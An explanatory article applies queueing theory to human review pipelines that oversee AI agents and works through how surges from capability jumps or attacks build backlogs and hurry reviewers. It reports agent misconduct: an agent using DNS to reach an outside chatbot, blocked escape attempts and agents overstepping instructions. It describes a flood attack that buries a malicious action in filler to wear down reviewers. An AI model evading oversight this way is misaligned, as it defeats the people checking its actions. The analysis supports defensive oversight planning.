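# Slack Capacity in AI Oversight: Preparing Human Review for Sudden Surges

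## What an AI review pipeline does and what slack capacity means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out through tools such as a command line or a web browser. Companies that run agents use review pipelines to watch them. In a review pipeline, an automated monitor flags suspicious actions, a triage step orders the flagged cases by risk, people examine the riskiest cases, and an incident team steps in when something has gone wrong. Slack capacity is the review capacity a pipeline has beyond what its ordinary load uses. A pipeline staffed for ordinary days has little of it, which may matter a good deal when a stronger model or an attack multiplies the work, though companies could also prepare in ways other than keeping spare reviewers.

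The human part of these pipelines is small. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects what the leading developers have disclosed. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of agents' sessions) a week, and people read about 50 of them. At OpenAI, between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions are escalated for review.

### One action, from monitor to incident team

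Suppose a coding agent, halfway through a long job, tries to send a file to an outside server. Does the action have to wait until it has been reviewed?

Agents in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, work inside a sandbox, a walled-off computing environment where most of their actions run without approval. In the tool's Auto-review mode, an action that would reach outside the sandbox goes first to a separate AI agent, which approves or refuses it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Anthropic uses a blunter control for its internal cybersecurity evaluations. *Improving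 our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

In both designs, the action waits for a machine's decision, and a person comes in afterwards or not at all. Most human review is retrospective. Offline monitors read transcripts of work the agent has already done, and often only a sample of them. A security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists Anthropic's sampling rates, which include 25% of the impactful tool calls from common coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools. A second stage, triage, then filters out false alarms and passes about 50 sessions a week to researchers, which sets the size of the human queue. If a company tunes this filter to pass only what its people can read, a surge may never show up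 as a backlog, because researchers still receive the same 50 sessions, drawn from a much larger pool.

The effect of a delay depends on whether review comes before or after the action. When an action needs approval first, the agent sits idle and the user gets impatient. Trębacz and colleagues report that users who tire of approving requests switch to a mode with no sandbox restrictions, or write rules that approve every command beginning with "python". Slow blocking review can therefore lead to no review at all. If review comes afterward, the agent keeps acting in the meantime, and any harm can continue until someone notices it. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, points to an incident of April 2026 that went undetected for roughly three months, until the company began reading back through its evaluation transcripts in July. Engineers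 say that a pipeline "fails closed" if the action waits when review is late, and "fails open" if the action goes ahead.

Incident response comes last, and it can be the slowest step. Pistillo and colleagues cite a case disclosed by OpenAI in which an agent used DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run went on for another 2.5 hours before anyone stopped it. A shorter queue would have saved at most three minutes, so spare reviewers don't help if too few people have the authority to stop a run.

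### The quantities, in one small example

A hypothetical team that receives 60 flagged cases an hour, around the clock, would get about 10,000 a week. That is a tenth of the number Anthropic's monitors flag each week and two hundred times the number that people at Anthropic read.

Sixty an hour is the team's arrival rate. Say each case takes a reviewer six minutes, counting any later rework; that is the handling time. The incoming work then needs 360 reviewer-minutes every hour. Eight reviewers on shift supply 480. Utilization, the share of available reviewer time that incoming work uses up, is 75%. The basic requirement, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) formulates it, is only that

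volume × review time per item ≤ reviewer time available,

where the review time is the time an item needs at the depth the institution requires. The qualification matters, since any team can satisfy the inequality by skimming.

The backlog is the number of cases that have arrived but not been decided. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents* (2026), a simulation of mixed teams of people and agents, calculates it as the old queue plus new arrivals minus resolved cases, and never less than zero. In that model, agents also escalate more often per finished item as technical debt builds up, so poor early work adds to later arrivals. The example team can decide 80 cases an hour and receives 60, so its backlog stays small, but it doesn't stay at zero because cases arrive in bunches. Waits lengthen well before utilization reaches 100%.

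The team's slack capacity is the remaining 120 minutes, or 20 cases an hour. This is standing slack, which means two reviewers' worth of time is on shift and paid for whether or not it is needed. A team can also keep an on-call reserve. If four more trained people can start within an hour, the ceiling rises to 120 cases an hour. Keeping them on call costs much less than having four people on shift, but they contribute nothing until they start.

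Slack capacity differs from waste because it can take cases in a surge, though the two may look alike on a quiet day. A reviewer who lacks permission to open the relevant transcripts, or has never been trained on that kind of case, could not help in a surge, even if idle. Reviewers who spend quiet hours re-reading old decisions still count as slack if they can drop that work at once.

### Three routes to a surge

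A surge is a rise in review work well beyond ordinary variation. More cases, harder cases or fewer reviewers can cause one, and the example team falls behind in each situation.

| | Cases arriving per hour | Minutes per case | Reviewers | Most they can decide per hour | Backlog growth per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary load | 60 | 6 | 8 | 80 | none |
| More cases | 120 | 6 | 8 | 80 | 40 |
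| Harder cases | 60 | 12 | 8 | 40 | 20 |
| Fewer reviewers | 60 | 6 | 5 | 50 | 10 |

More cases to review do not necessarily mean more misbehavior. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, which produces one false alarm per hundred actions and 10,000 per million. If agents take more actions, the queue grows in proportion, even when every agent behaves well.

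A rise in case difficulty is easier to miss than a rise in volume, because the number of arrivals stays flat while the team falls behind. Cases may be longer, require expertise that few reviewers have, or leave competent reviewers disagreeing. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) used three AI personas in place of human reviewers to label 125 agent actions chosen to be difficult. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Personas are a weak substitute for people, but if real reviewers disagree anywhere near as often, hard cases will need second opinions, and a second opinion alone can double the handling time.

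Illness, resignations and incidents can all leave a pipeline short of reviewers. Researchers in AI control, the study of how to keep untrusted models in check, read Anthropic's fifty sessions a week. A serious incident would plausibly pull these same researchers onto other work just as the number of flags increases.

The effects of these routes also multiply. If a more capable model doubles both the number of cases and the time each one takes, the workload quadruples, and the example team of eight reviewers has enough work for 24.

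### Spikes, steps and floods

How long a surge lasts matters as much as its size. If arrivals double for two hours and then return to normal (a spike), the example team ends up 80 cases behind, and its standing slack clears them in the next four hours. If arrivals double and stay at that level (a step), the team is 960 cases behind after a day and the backlog keeps growing. In a step, slack only gives the company time to hire more reviewers, automate some of the work or run fewer agents.

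A capability jump tends to cause a step, or lasting rise, in review work because companies rarely go back to a worse model. Users give the better model longer jobs and wider permissions, and they keep doing so. The rise may be gradual. Pistillo and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's own measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads" went from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Steps also vary in size. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi estimates that the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was worth several ordinary release cycles. A staffing plan based on earlier releases would have provided too few reviewers.

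Anthropic had a lasting surge in its training operation. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to judge each flagged environment, and faults began to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them. In April Anthropic froze all changes to these environments for roughly a month and rebuilt the review process, flagging more than 10% of the environments along the way. The surge came from the company's own pace of production, so the case doesn't prove anything about capability jumps, but the effect on the review team looks like what such a jump would cause.

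Attack campaigns tend to cause temporary spikes in review work, because an attacker has a target and a budget, and at some point succeeds, gives up or loses access. The attack leaves a large but finite amount of evidence to review. For example, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, counted more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents behind the July 2026 attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. But when other attackers copy a method that works, the amount of review work stays higher than it was before the spike.

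A flood is a surge that an adversary times and aims at the reviewers. Turan simulated one in which the attacker hides a single malicious action among harmless filler, and every filler action that reaches the reviewer uses up some of their attention. Under a policy that sends 88% of routine actions to a person, 50 filler actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. Under a policy that sends 26%, the attack failed every time until the filler reached about 100 actions. The simulation assumed a fatigue curve and involved no human reviewers, so the percentages only illustrate the mechanism. Because an adversary can choose to attack during a shift change or a holiday weekend, planning needs to account for the team's lowest slack rather than its average.

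### The dispute over slack

People who favor slack start from the fact that human capacity grows slowly: a company can start ten thousand more agents in an afternoon, but training reviewers takes longer. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review 50 a week. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take nearly two years, and the agents may still be running and generating more flags. Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could work faster in an emergency but doubt that this would be enough. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, also lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as a failure to plan for.

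In the model from *Queue & AI* (2026), congestion also leads reviewers to check fewer outputs, because each minute spent checking one output delays everything behind it. Reviewers in a pipeline tuned for efficiency would then be least careful during an attack or just after the release of a stronger model, when care matters most.

The first argument against slack capacity is its cost. The example team needs only six of its eight reviewers in an ordinary hour, so a quarter of its payroll goes to slack. Nobody knows how large a surge will be, either. To withstand a tenfold surge, the team would need 60 reviewers but have ordinary work for only six. Pistillo's own scenario also supports the objection, since doubling the review team would still leave a backlog of about a year. Companies can also borrow staff instead of keeping slack. In spring 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers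 to security, reliability and privacy work, and most teams had met the criteria for going back by early summer. Borrowing on that timescale suits a sustained increase in work better than a surge that lasts one night.

On this view, the money should go toward sending people fewer cases. Trębacz and colleagues report that their automated reviewer stops a session for human approval about 200 times less often than manual approval does, and adding computing power is quicker than training staff. Turan's simulation also supports this view, since the policy that escalated less was safer under attack.

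Automated review requires extra computing power and misses some violations. OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident with stricter isolation and continuous monitoring, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing overhead during development at 20%. OpenAI's automated reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Stronger models did better in the same tests, so the miss rate should fall. But Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the tool as a guarantee, or as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intent.

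Human reviewers also miss problems. Some at Anthropic dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It is unclear whether these reviewers were rushed, which matters because adding reviewers can reduce time pressure but won't correct poor judgment.

Much of the disagreement stems from two things that neither side can yet measure well. The first is how large future surges will be. Two spare reviewers and four on call are enough for the example team at double the ordinary load, but they make little difference at ten times the load. The second is whether automated reviewers fail on the same cases as the monitors that come before them. If they do, adding more automated reviewers leaves the same gaps, and people are the only independent check in the pipeline.

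## Working out how many reviewers ordinary load needs

Suppose a deployment produces 60,000 transcripts an hour (1.44 million a day) and its monitor flags one in a thousand. Reviewers then receive 60 cases an hour. Agents' sessions can be long, so assume each case takes ten minutes to review. That makes 600 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep ten reviewers busy without a break. Queueing theorists call this the offered load and measure it in erlangs. One erlang is one person's full time, so the load here is ten erlangs.

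The load is the product of transcripts per hour, flag rate and handling time, so a change in any one of them changes the load by the same percentage. If the monitor flags 1.1 transcripts per thousand instead of 1, six more cases arrive each hour, enough to keep another reviewer working nonstop. At two per thousand, the load is 20. Engineers who adjust the monitor's threshold therefore also change how many reviewers the company needs.

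*SARC* (2026), a design for enforcing rules on AI agents while they run, also concludes that nobody can sensibly choose the rule for escalating to a person separately from the staffing behind it. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) adjusts the rule to fit the staffing. In its model, an AI system refers a case to a human expert when its prediction is too uncertain, and if experts are scarce, the system raises its tolerance for error until the referrals fit their capacity. This keeps the queue short but lets more mistakes through. A company that does this should record how many cases the system would have referred at its original threshold, so that it can still see the real load.

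### Little's law

The simplest result in queueing theory links the number of cases in a system to the time they spend there:

average number in the system = arrival rate × average time in the system.

Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, explain the law by counting total case-minutes in two ways. Over a day, someone could count the cases present in each minute and add up the counts, or add up the minutes each case stayed. Both sums give the same total. Dividing that total by the number of minutes in the day gives the average number of cases present, and dividing it by the number of cases gives the average stay. The first average divided by the second is the arrival rate.

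The law holds whatever the number of reviewers, the order in which they take cases, or the spread of handling times. In the example, one case arrives per minute and spends ten minutes with a reviewer, so on average ten cases are under review, which equals the offered load. The law also applies to the waiting line alone. If about 30 cases are waiting whenever a team leader checks, the average wait is about 30 minutes, and there is no need to time individual cases. Little and Graves apply the law to a student who gets 50 emails a day and has 150 unanswered on average, and find that the student takes an average of three days to reply.

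The system needs to be in a steady state, or the count has to start and end with the system empty. A team whose backlog is still growing can't calculate the eventual wait from today's queue.

Averages also don't show how high peaks go. Little and Graves describe a maternity ward that admits five mothers a day, who stay an average of two and a half days, so the ward uses 12.5 beds on average. They point out that 13 beds would be too few because occupancy varies. The example team needs more than ten reviewers for the same reason.

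### How long cases wait

With exactly ten reviewers, utilization is 100%, but cases don't arrive at regular one-minute intervals. Some reviewers are idle in quiet spells, because they can't work on cases that haven't arrived yet, and the team has no spare time later to clear the queues that form in busy spells. Over time the average queue grows without limit, so the team needs at least 11 people on shift. How many more it needs depends on how long cases can wait.

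The usual tool for this is the Erlang C model, which call centers use widely. It rests on several assumptions. Cases arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate (a Poisson process). Handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which many cases are short and a few are long. Identical reviewers take cases from one shared queue in order of arrival, and no case leaves before a reviewer has dealt with it. Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, give the formulas. For a load of R and a team of s reviewers, the chance that a new case has to wait is

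C = A / [A + (1 − ρ) × B],

where ρ is the utilization, R/s; A is Rˢ/s!; and B is the sum 1 + R + R²/2! + … + Rˢ⁻¹/(s − 1)!. The mean wait is then

C × handling time / (s − R).

For 11 reviewers, A is about 2,505, B is about 12,842 and 1 − ρ is 1/11, so C is 0.68. Since s − R is 1, the mean wait is 0.68 × 10 minutes, or 6.8 minutes.

| Reviewers | Utilization | Share of cases that wait | Mean wait, all cases | Mean wait, cases that wait | Share waiting over 10 minutes |
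|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 91% | 68% | 6.8 min | 10 min | 25% |
| 12 | 83% | 45% | 2.2 min | 5 min | 6% |
| 13 | 77% | 29% | 1.0 min | 3.3 min | 1.4% |
| 15 | 67% | 10% | 0.2 min | 2 min | under 0.1% |

The twelfth reviewer adds 9% to the payroll but cuts the mean wait by two-thirds. The wait falls this much because the extra reviewer doubles the spare capacity that clears the queue (s − R in the formula), from one person's time to two. Fewer cases also arrive when everyone is busy. The gains shrink quickly after the twelfth reviewer, and the fourteenth and fifteenth together save about 45 seconds per case.

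A small rise in load can also make waits much longer. With 12 reviewers, raising the flag rate from 1 to 1.1 per thousand increases the mean wait from 2.2 to 6.9 minutes, and at 1.2 per thousand the reviewers have no spare time.

Facebook's simulation of its content moderation, described in *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), showed this pattern. Giving reviewers in Texas one more queue added about 3% to their work and raised their utilization from 96.4% to 99.6%. The average time between a post being queued and a decision rose from about three minutes to more than 22. Judged by hours alone, Texas could have taken the extra queue, because it had 1,660 reviewer-hours for 1,653 hours of work.

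To judge whether waits are too long, *SARC* suggests comparing the mean wait with the time in which someone can still undo the action cheaply. One of its examples gives a manager 600 seconds to rule on any purchase order of €50,000 or more. The mean is a weak test, however, because with 11 reviewers it is well under ten minutes, yet a quarter of cases wait more than ten minutes. The review itself also takes time. If handling times are exponential with a mean of ten minutes, 37% of cases would overrun a 600-second limit even if a reviewer picked up every one immediately. Extra staff won't shorten the review itself, so decisions with a deadline that short need a quicker kind of review.

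Triage also changes which cases wait longest. Suppose 12 reviewers always take the riskiest tenth of cases first, without interrupting work they have begun. In the Erlang C model, those cases wait about 25 seconds on average and the rest about two and a half minutes, while the overall mean stays at 2.2 minutes. The riskiest cases are reviewed much sooner without extra staff, provided that triage identifies them correctly.

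### Uneven cases and bursts

Two teams with the same utilization can have very different waits. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula shows why, for a single server and Poisson arrivals but any spread of handling times:

mean wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × mean service time.

The first term measures congestion. It is 5 at a utilization of 83% and 10 at 91%, and it grows without limit as utilization approaches 100%. The middle term measures how much service times vary. In it, c² is the variance of the service time divided by the square of its mean, which is 0 if every case takes equally long and 1 for the exponential distribution. The wait would therefore be half as long with equal service times as under Erlang's assumptions. The last term is the time the server takes per case.

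*Queue & AI* applies this formula to human review of AI output by treating the whole team as a single reviewer, so 12 people who each take ten minutes per case become one who takes 50 seconds. This gives a mean wait of 5 × 1 × 50 seconds, or 4.2 minutes, nearly double the Erlang C figure. The estimate is higher because the single reviewer is busy 83% of the time, whereas all 12 separate reviewers are busy at once only 45% of the time. For a team this small, a common approximation works better, which is to multiply the Erlang C wait by the formula's middle term.

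If nine cases in ten take five minutes and the tenth takes 55, the average is still ten minutes, but c² is 2.25 and the middle term is 1.6. With 12 reviewers, the mean wait rises from 2.2 to about 3.7 minutes at the same utilization, because each long case occupies a reviewer for nearly an hour.

AI assistance can reduce the average time a task takes but make task times more variable. In an example from *Queue & AI*, a task takes about an hour by hand. With AI help, a person spends half an hour checking a draft, but in 15% of cases an error gets past the check and comes back as rework. The average time falls to 0.85 hours, while c² rises from 0.10 to 1.25. If a task arrives every two hours on average, the mean wait rises from 33 minutes to 42. AI help shortens the wait only above about 0.76 tasks an hour, when the manual process is already close to its limit. The numbers are illustrative,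 but a tool that summarizes flagged transcripts for reviewers could plausibly have the same effect, and a company that tracked only average handling time would consider the tool a success despite the longer waits.

Arrivals can be uneven as well. Kingman's approximation covers this by replacing the 1 in the middle term with a second measure of variability:

mean wait ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (cₐ² + c²)/2 × mean service time,

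where cₐ² is the variance of the gaps between arrivals divided by the square of the mean gap. Poisson arrivals have a cₐ² of 1, which brings back the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula. The approximation is most accurate near full utilization. Suppose the gaps in the example still average one minute but have a standard deviation of two minutes, so that cases tend to come in clumps. Then cₐ² is 4. Combined with the uneven handling times, this gives a middle term of 3.1, and the 12 reviewers' mean wait becomes roughly seven minutes. Getting back below two minutes would take 14 reviewers.

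c² is hard to measure in practice because it depends mostly on rare, long cases, and a week of logs may contain hardly any of them. *Queue & AI* recommends following tasks after handoff and recording any later correction, since a log that stops at the first decision makes handling times look shorter and less variable than they are.

### Square-root staffing and pooling

Imagine for a moment that the company had unlimited reviewers, so that no case ever waited. The number busy at any moment would vary around ten, and under Erlang's assumptions its standard deviation would be the square root of ten, about 3.2. That suggests a rule of thumb for the real team, which is to staff the load plus a multiple of its square root:

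s = R + β√R.

The multiplier β is the number of standard deviations of spare capacity the team keeps. Thirteen reviewers correspond to a β of about 0.95. *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) calls the second part of the sum a "variability hedge".

Each value of β goes with a roughly constant chance that a case has to wait, whatever the size of the team. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues give the limit for very large teams as

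1 / [1 + β × Φ(β)/φ(β)],

where φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the area under it up to β. According to *The restricted Erlang-R Queue* (2016), which studies services whose customers come back for more, approximations of this kind are already sharp for small systems. For 12 reviewers and a load of ten the formula gives 41%, against an exact figure of 45%, which is good enough for a first plan.

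The square-root rule matters most when a deployment grows. If the load rises tenfold, to 100, and the company still keeps three spare reviewers, about two-thirds of cases will wait. If it keeps 30% spare, almost none will wait, but on average 30 people will have nothing to review. The rule gives about 109 reviewers. About the same share of cases then wait as with 13 reviewers at a load of ten, but slack falls from 30% of the load to 9%.

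Splitting a team therefore increases the number of reviewers needed, because reviewers on one product can be idle while cases wait on another. Suppose the company assigns reviewers to five products, each of which produces 12 cases an hour, a load of two. With three reviewers per product, 15 in all, the mean wait is 4.4 minutes. If the same 15 work as one pooled team, it is 12 seconds. To get the mean wait below a minute, the five teams need four reviewers each, or 20 in all, while a pooled team needs 13, so splitting the team raises the slack required from three people to ten.

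Pooling works only if reviewers have the permissions and training to handle one another's cases. *When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) cites research in which pooling backfires because staff respond strategically. Reviewers might, for example, leave long transcripts for someone else when nobody is assigned to them. Pooling is still probably the cheapest way to shorten ordinary waits, but managers should watch which cases get passed over.

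### Where review work breaks the assumptions

Flags are not independent. An agent that does one odd thing may do it in fifty sessions, and a change to the monitor can produce the same false alarm across a deployment. Makhijani and colleagues describe how a user's report about one Facebook page can create separate jobs for individual posts on it, and how two reports of the same post create two jobs. Such clumps can last longer than Kingman's formula allows for, since the formula treats each gap between arrivals as unrelated to the one before.

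Review decisions also create new arrivals. Lin and Zhang model a workflow in which an automated judge screens AI output before people see it and sends back whatever it rejects. Some of the rejected work was fine, and redoing it takes up capacity. In their model, it is best to use the judge as much as possible when human reviewers are the bottleneck, but to use it less when the AI workers producing the output are, even if the judge has spare capacity. For the example team, suppose each case has a one-in-five chance of coming back for another ten-minute review after every decision. The 60 new cases an hour become 75 reviews, the load becomes 12.5, and 12 reviewers can no longer keep up. A planner can count this rework as extra arrivals or as extra handling time, but not both.

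Arrival rates also vary by time of day, so the staffing calculation has to be done hour by hour. An average of 60 cases an hour could mean 90 by day and 30 by night. Thirteen reviewers can decide 78 cases an hour, so over a 12-hour day they would fall 144 cases behind and spend three hours of the night catching up. Scheduling 19 reviewers by day and seven by night uses the same number of reviewer-hours and keeps the mean wait below two minutes around the clock.

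Handling time also varies. Facebook's moderation jobs took from a few seconds to many minutes. Reviewers also speed up under pressure, so measuring a hurried team will underestimate the time a proper review takes. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where promotions reduce the hours an examiner gets for each application. Examiners then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. The ten minutes in the example should therefore come from cases that reviewers handled properly and without hurrying. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by risk tier and period. With a ceiling of five cases an hour, the example team would need at least 12 reviewers, before accounting for waiting times.

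Reviewers also differ in speed and skill. *Many Server Queueing Models with Heterogeneous Servers and Parameter Uncertainty* (2018) extends square-root staffing to people who work at different speeds, so the method can still be used when speeds vary. Differences in skill are harder to handle because reviewers can no longer all draw on the same pool of cases. Suppose a fifth of the cases need a security specialist, and three of the 13 reviewers are specialists who handle only those cases. Security cases then wait 4.4 minutes on average and the others wait two, whereas every case would wait one minute on average if any reviewer could take it. If the security cases are also the dangerous ones, the overall average understates the wait that matters most. *Queue & AI* similarly argues that capacity should be measured by the time of the scarcest layer of reviewers, often the senior people who take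 escalations, rather than by headcount.

Finally, the formulas count only people on shift. Staffing thirteen seats around the clock takes 2,184 hours a week. If an employee supplies 30 hours of actual review a week, after meetings, training, leave and breaks, the company has to employ about 73 people. The 30 hours is a guess, and the real figure may be hard to measure. Makhijani and colleagues report that reviewers' productive hours often don't match their working hours, and that Facebook could estimate inactivity from signs such as a lack of mouse and keyboard use.

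Because the work departed from the model in so many ways, Facebook's researchers gave up on closed formulas and built a simulator that replays past jobs with their real handling times, transfers and reviewer schedules. A company with a few months of good logs could do the same. Erlang C is still useful before those logs exist, and later for checking whether a simulation's result is plausible, but its estimate for review work is best treated as a minimum.

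### Ordinary randomness and shared causes

The square-root rule requires few extra reviewers because independent fluctuations partly cancel out, as when one agent's bad minute coincides with another's good one. They cancel more completely in larger deployments. The effects of a cause that hits every agent at once don't cancel. Suppose the average arrival rate is itself uncertain, with a standard deviation of 20%. At a load of ten, this raises the standard deviation of the number of busy reviewers only from 3.2 to 3.7. At a load of 100, it raises it from 10 to 22, so a hedge based on the square-root rule is less than half the size it should be. Large, efficient, well-pooled teams are the most exposed to this mistake because they have the least slack relative to their load.

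A new model release, an attack or a faulty monitor update can make the monitor flag many transcripts at once. The three spare reviewers in a team of 13 cope well with random bunching when cases average 60 an hour, but even with them the team can decide at most 78 cases an hour. The monitor would send that many if it flagged 1.3 transcripts per thousand instead of 1, and at any higher rate the backlog would grow for as long as the rate lasted.

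## Working out what a surge does to the backlog and to the quality of review

Erlang C gives no waiting time for a team that receives more cases than it can decide, because the queue never settles. During a surge, a planner can use subtraction instead:

backlog growth per hour = cases arriving per hour − cases decided per hour.

This calculation treats cases as a steady flow and leaves out random bunching. With a 12-person team, bunching adds about two minutes to the mean wait for a case, which hardly matters once cases wait for hours.

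### An eight-hour spike

Suppose arrivals at the example team triple from 60 cases an hour to 180 for eight hours, then return to normal. Jumps nearly this large happen. According to *Flow-by-Flow*, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the rise to AI-assisted drafting.

At ten minutes a case, 12 reviewers decide 72 cases an hour. Their backlog grows by 108 an hour and reaches 864 when the spike ends. After that they can decide only 12 more cases an hour than they receive, so they need another 72 hours to catch up. Fifteen reviewers decide 90 an hour. Their backlog reaches 720, and they clear it within 24 hours of the spike ending.

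| Reviewers | Cases decided per hour | Backlog when the spike ends | Hours to clear it | Total delay (case-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 72 | 864 | 72 | 34,600 |
| 13 | 78 | 816 | 45 | 21,800 |
| 15 | 90 | 720 | 24 | 11,500 |
| 20 | 120 | 480 | 8 | 3,800 |
| 30 | 180 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three extra reviewers lower the peak backlog by only a sixth, but they shorten the recovery by two-thirds. During the surge, they add 18 decisions an hour, while the backlog would otherwise grow by 108 cases an hour. After the surge, the same 18 decisions raise the team's surplus capacity from 12 cases an hour to 30. Modest slack therefore helps mostly after the surge is over. Preventing the backlog altogether would take 30 reviewers, three times as many as the ordinary load requires.

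A long recovery also delays cases that had nothing to do with the surge. If 12 reviewers take cases in order of arrival, a case that comes in two days after the spike ended still waits four hours. A second spike during the recovery would also add to the backlog left by the first. If an identical spike started two days after the first ended, when 288 cases were still waiting, the backlog would grow to 1,152.

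Triage protects the riskiest cases as long as the surge has an ordinary mix of cases. The riskiest tenth of 180 cases an hour is 18, which 12 reviewers can easily take first. If an attack produces 180 cases an hour that all look equally dangerous, ranking them achieves little.

Adding four people to the 12-person team only after the spike ends would still cut its recovery from 72 hours to 24. A tenfold spike, however, would leave either team with a backlog lasting days. After eight hours at 600 cases an hour, 12 reviewers would have about 4,200 cases left and need 15 days to catch up, while 15 reviewers would have about 4,100 left and need nearly six days.

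### A step that stays

Now suppose the company switches to a more capable model, and reviewers permanently need 20 minutes per case instead of 10 to understand what its agents did. Arrivals stay at 60 an hour. Each reviewer now decides three cases an hour, so 12 reviewers decide 36, and the backlog keeps growing by 24 an hour, or 576 a day. The company needs 20 reviewers to keep pace with arrivals, and by the square-root rule it needs about 24 to keep waits as short as they were with 13 reviewers and 10-minute cases.

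A team of 15 also falls behind, by 15 cases an hour. If the company can tolerate 1,000 undecided cases, 12 reviewers reach that limit in 42 hours and 15 reach it in 67. The three extra people delay this by about a day, which is enough time to run fewer agents and perhaps to change a tool that slows reviewers down, but hiring and training take much longer. After four weeks, the larger team would have a backlog of about 10,000 cases and the smaller one 16,000. If the larger team then grew to 25 people, it would need another four weeks to clear its backlog.

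A company that keeps adopting stronger models will go through several such steps, which over a few years look much like steady growth. *Flow-by-Flow* works out how long a fixed capacity lasts in that situation:

years until overload = ln(capacity ÷ load) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth).

If the load grows 30% a year, the 12 reviewers, who start with 1.2 times the capacity they need, can keep up for about eight months. Fifteen could keep up for about a year and a half. Doubling any team's capacity adds 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the load by 95% adds 11.4. Halving the growth rate to 15% nearly doubles the time that any given amount of slack lasts, so slowing growth eventually does more than adding people.

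The argument depends on capacity growing more slowly than load. If both grow at compound rates and capacity grows faster, overload never happens. Automated reviewers might make that possible, although *Flow-by-Flow* objects that someone would have to verify them too. The argument also applies to places where anyone may submit work, such as patent offices and courts. A company that runs its own agents partly chooses how fast its load grows, because it decides how many to run, but a company that sells agents to the public is more like a patent office.

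### Why busy reviewers check less

The calculations so far use the same review time for every case, however long the queue is. A team could also get through the eight-hour spike without a backlog by shortening reviews. If the 12 reviewers cut each review from ten minutes to four, they can decide 180 cases an hour.

The harm from hurried review is easy to overlook. Suppose 5% of flagged cases are real problems, and hurried reviewers catch 60% of them instead of 90%. During the surge, the number they miss rises from 0.3 an hour to 3.6, but the number they catch also rises, from 2.7 to 5.4, because there are more to find. A manager who tracked only catches and waiting times would think the team was doing very well.

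*Queue & AI*, by Silvia Bartolucci and Pierpaolo Vivo, derives how much checking a sensible reviewer would do as a queue builds up. In the paper, reviewers choose which AI drafts to check, but the reasoning also applies to a reviewer who can either investigate a flag or close it after a glance.

The reviewer first forms an impression of the draft and puts the probability of an error at π. Checking for a time r lowers this to πe^(−κr), where κ measures how effective the checking is. An error that escapes costs K. Each hour of checking costs θ, the price of the delay to other cases. The reviewer chooses r to make the total cost as small as possible:

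θr + Kπe^(−κr).

Before any checking, a little more of it costs θ per hour and saves κKπ per hour. If the saving is smaller than the cost, checking is not worth starting. The reviewer therefore checks a draft only if its risk is above

π* = θ/(κK).

When a draft's risk π is above the threshold π*, the reviewer continues until the saving has fallen to θ, which takes a time of (1/κ) × ln(π/π*). Every draft that gets checked is then left with a risk of exactly π*, so a rise in the threshold affects all drafts.

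Bartolucci and Vivo set θ equal to the extra waiting cost that a small increase in average review time imposes on the rest of the queue, so θ rises with congestion. Because less checking eases congestion and so lowers θ, they look for the value of θ at which the amounts of checking and congestion are consistent.

In the numerical example, drafts arrive at the same rate throughout, but the mix becomes riskier. Utilization rises from 50% to 62%, a level at which a team would not normally think of itself as overloaded, and the threshold rises from 0.106 to 0.329. A draft with a 30% chance of containing an error would get about half an hour of checking under the original mix and none under the riskier one. Average checking time falls from about 32 minutes to 21, and the share of errors missed rises from roughly a quarter to nearly half.

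These results come from a model whose parameters Bartolucci and Vivo chose, and no real reviewers took part. The modelled reviewers skip checks to minimize the total penalty as they see it, not because they are tired or careless. Their decisions therefore depend heavily on K, the penalty for a missed error. If K were ten times larger and θ stayed the same, the threshold would fall to a tenth of its value. For an agent trying to copy its own weights or disable a monitor, K may be so large that no realistic queue would justify skipping the check. But real reviewers can see the queue at any moment, while the harm from a missed error is abstract, so θ may well influence them more than it should.

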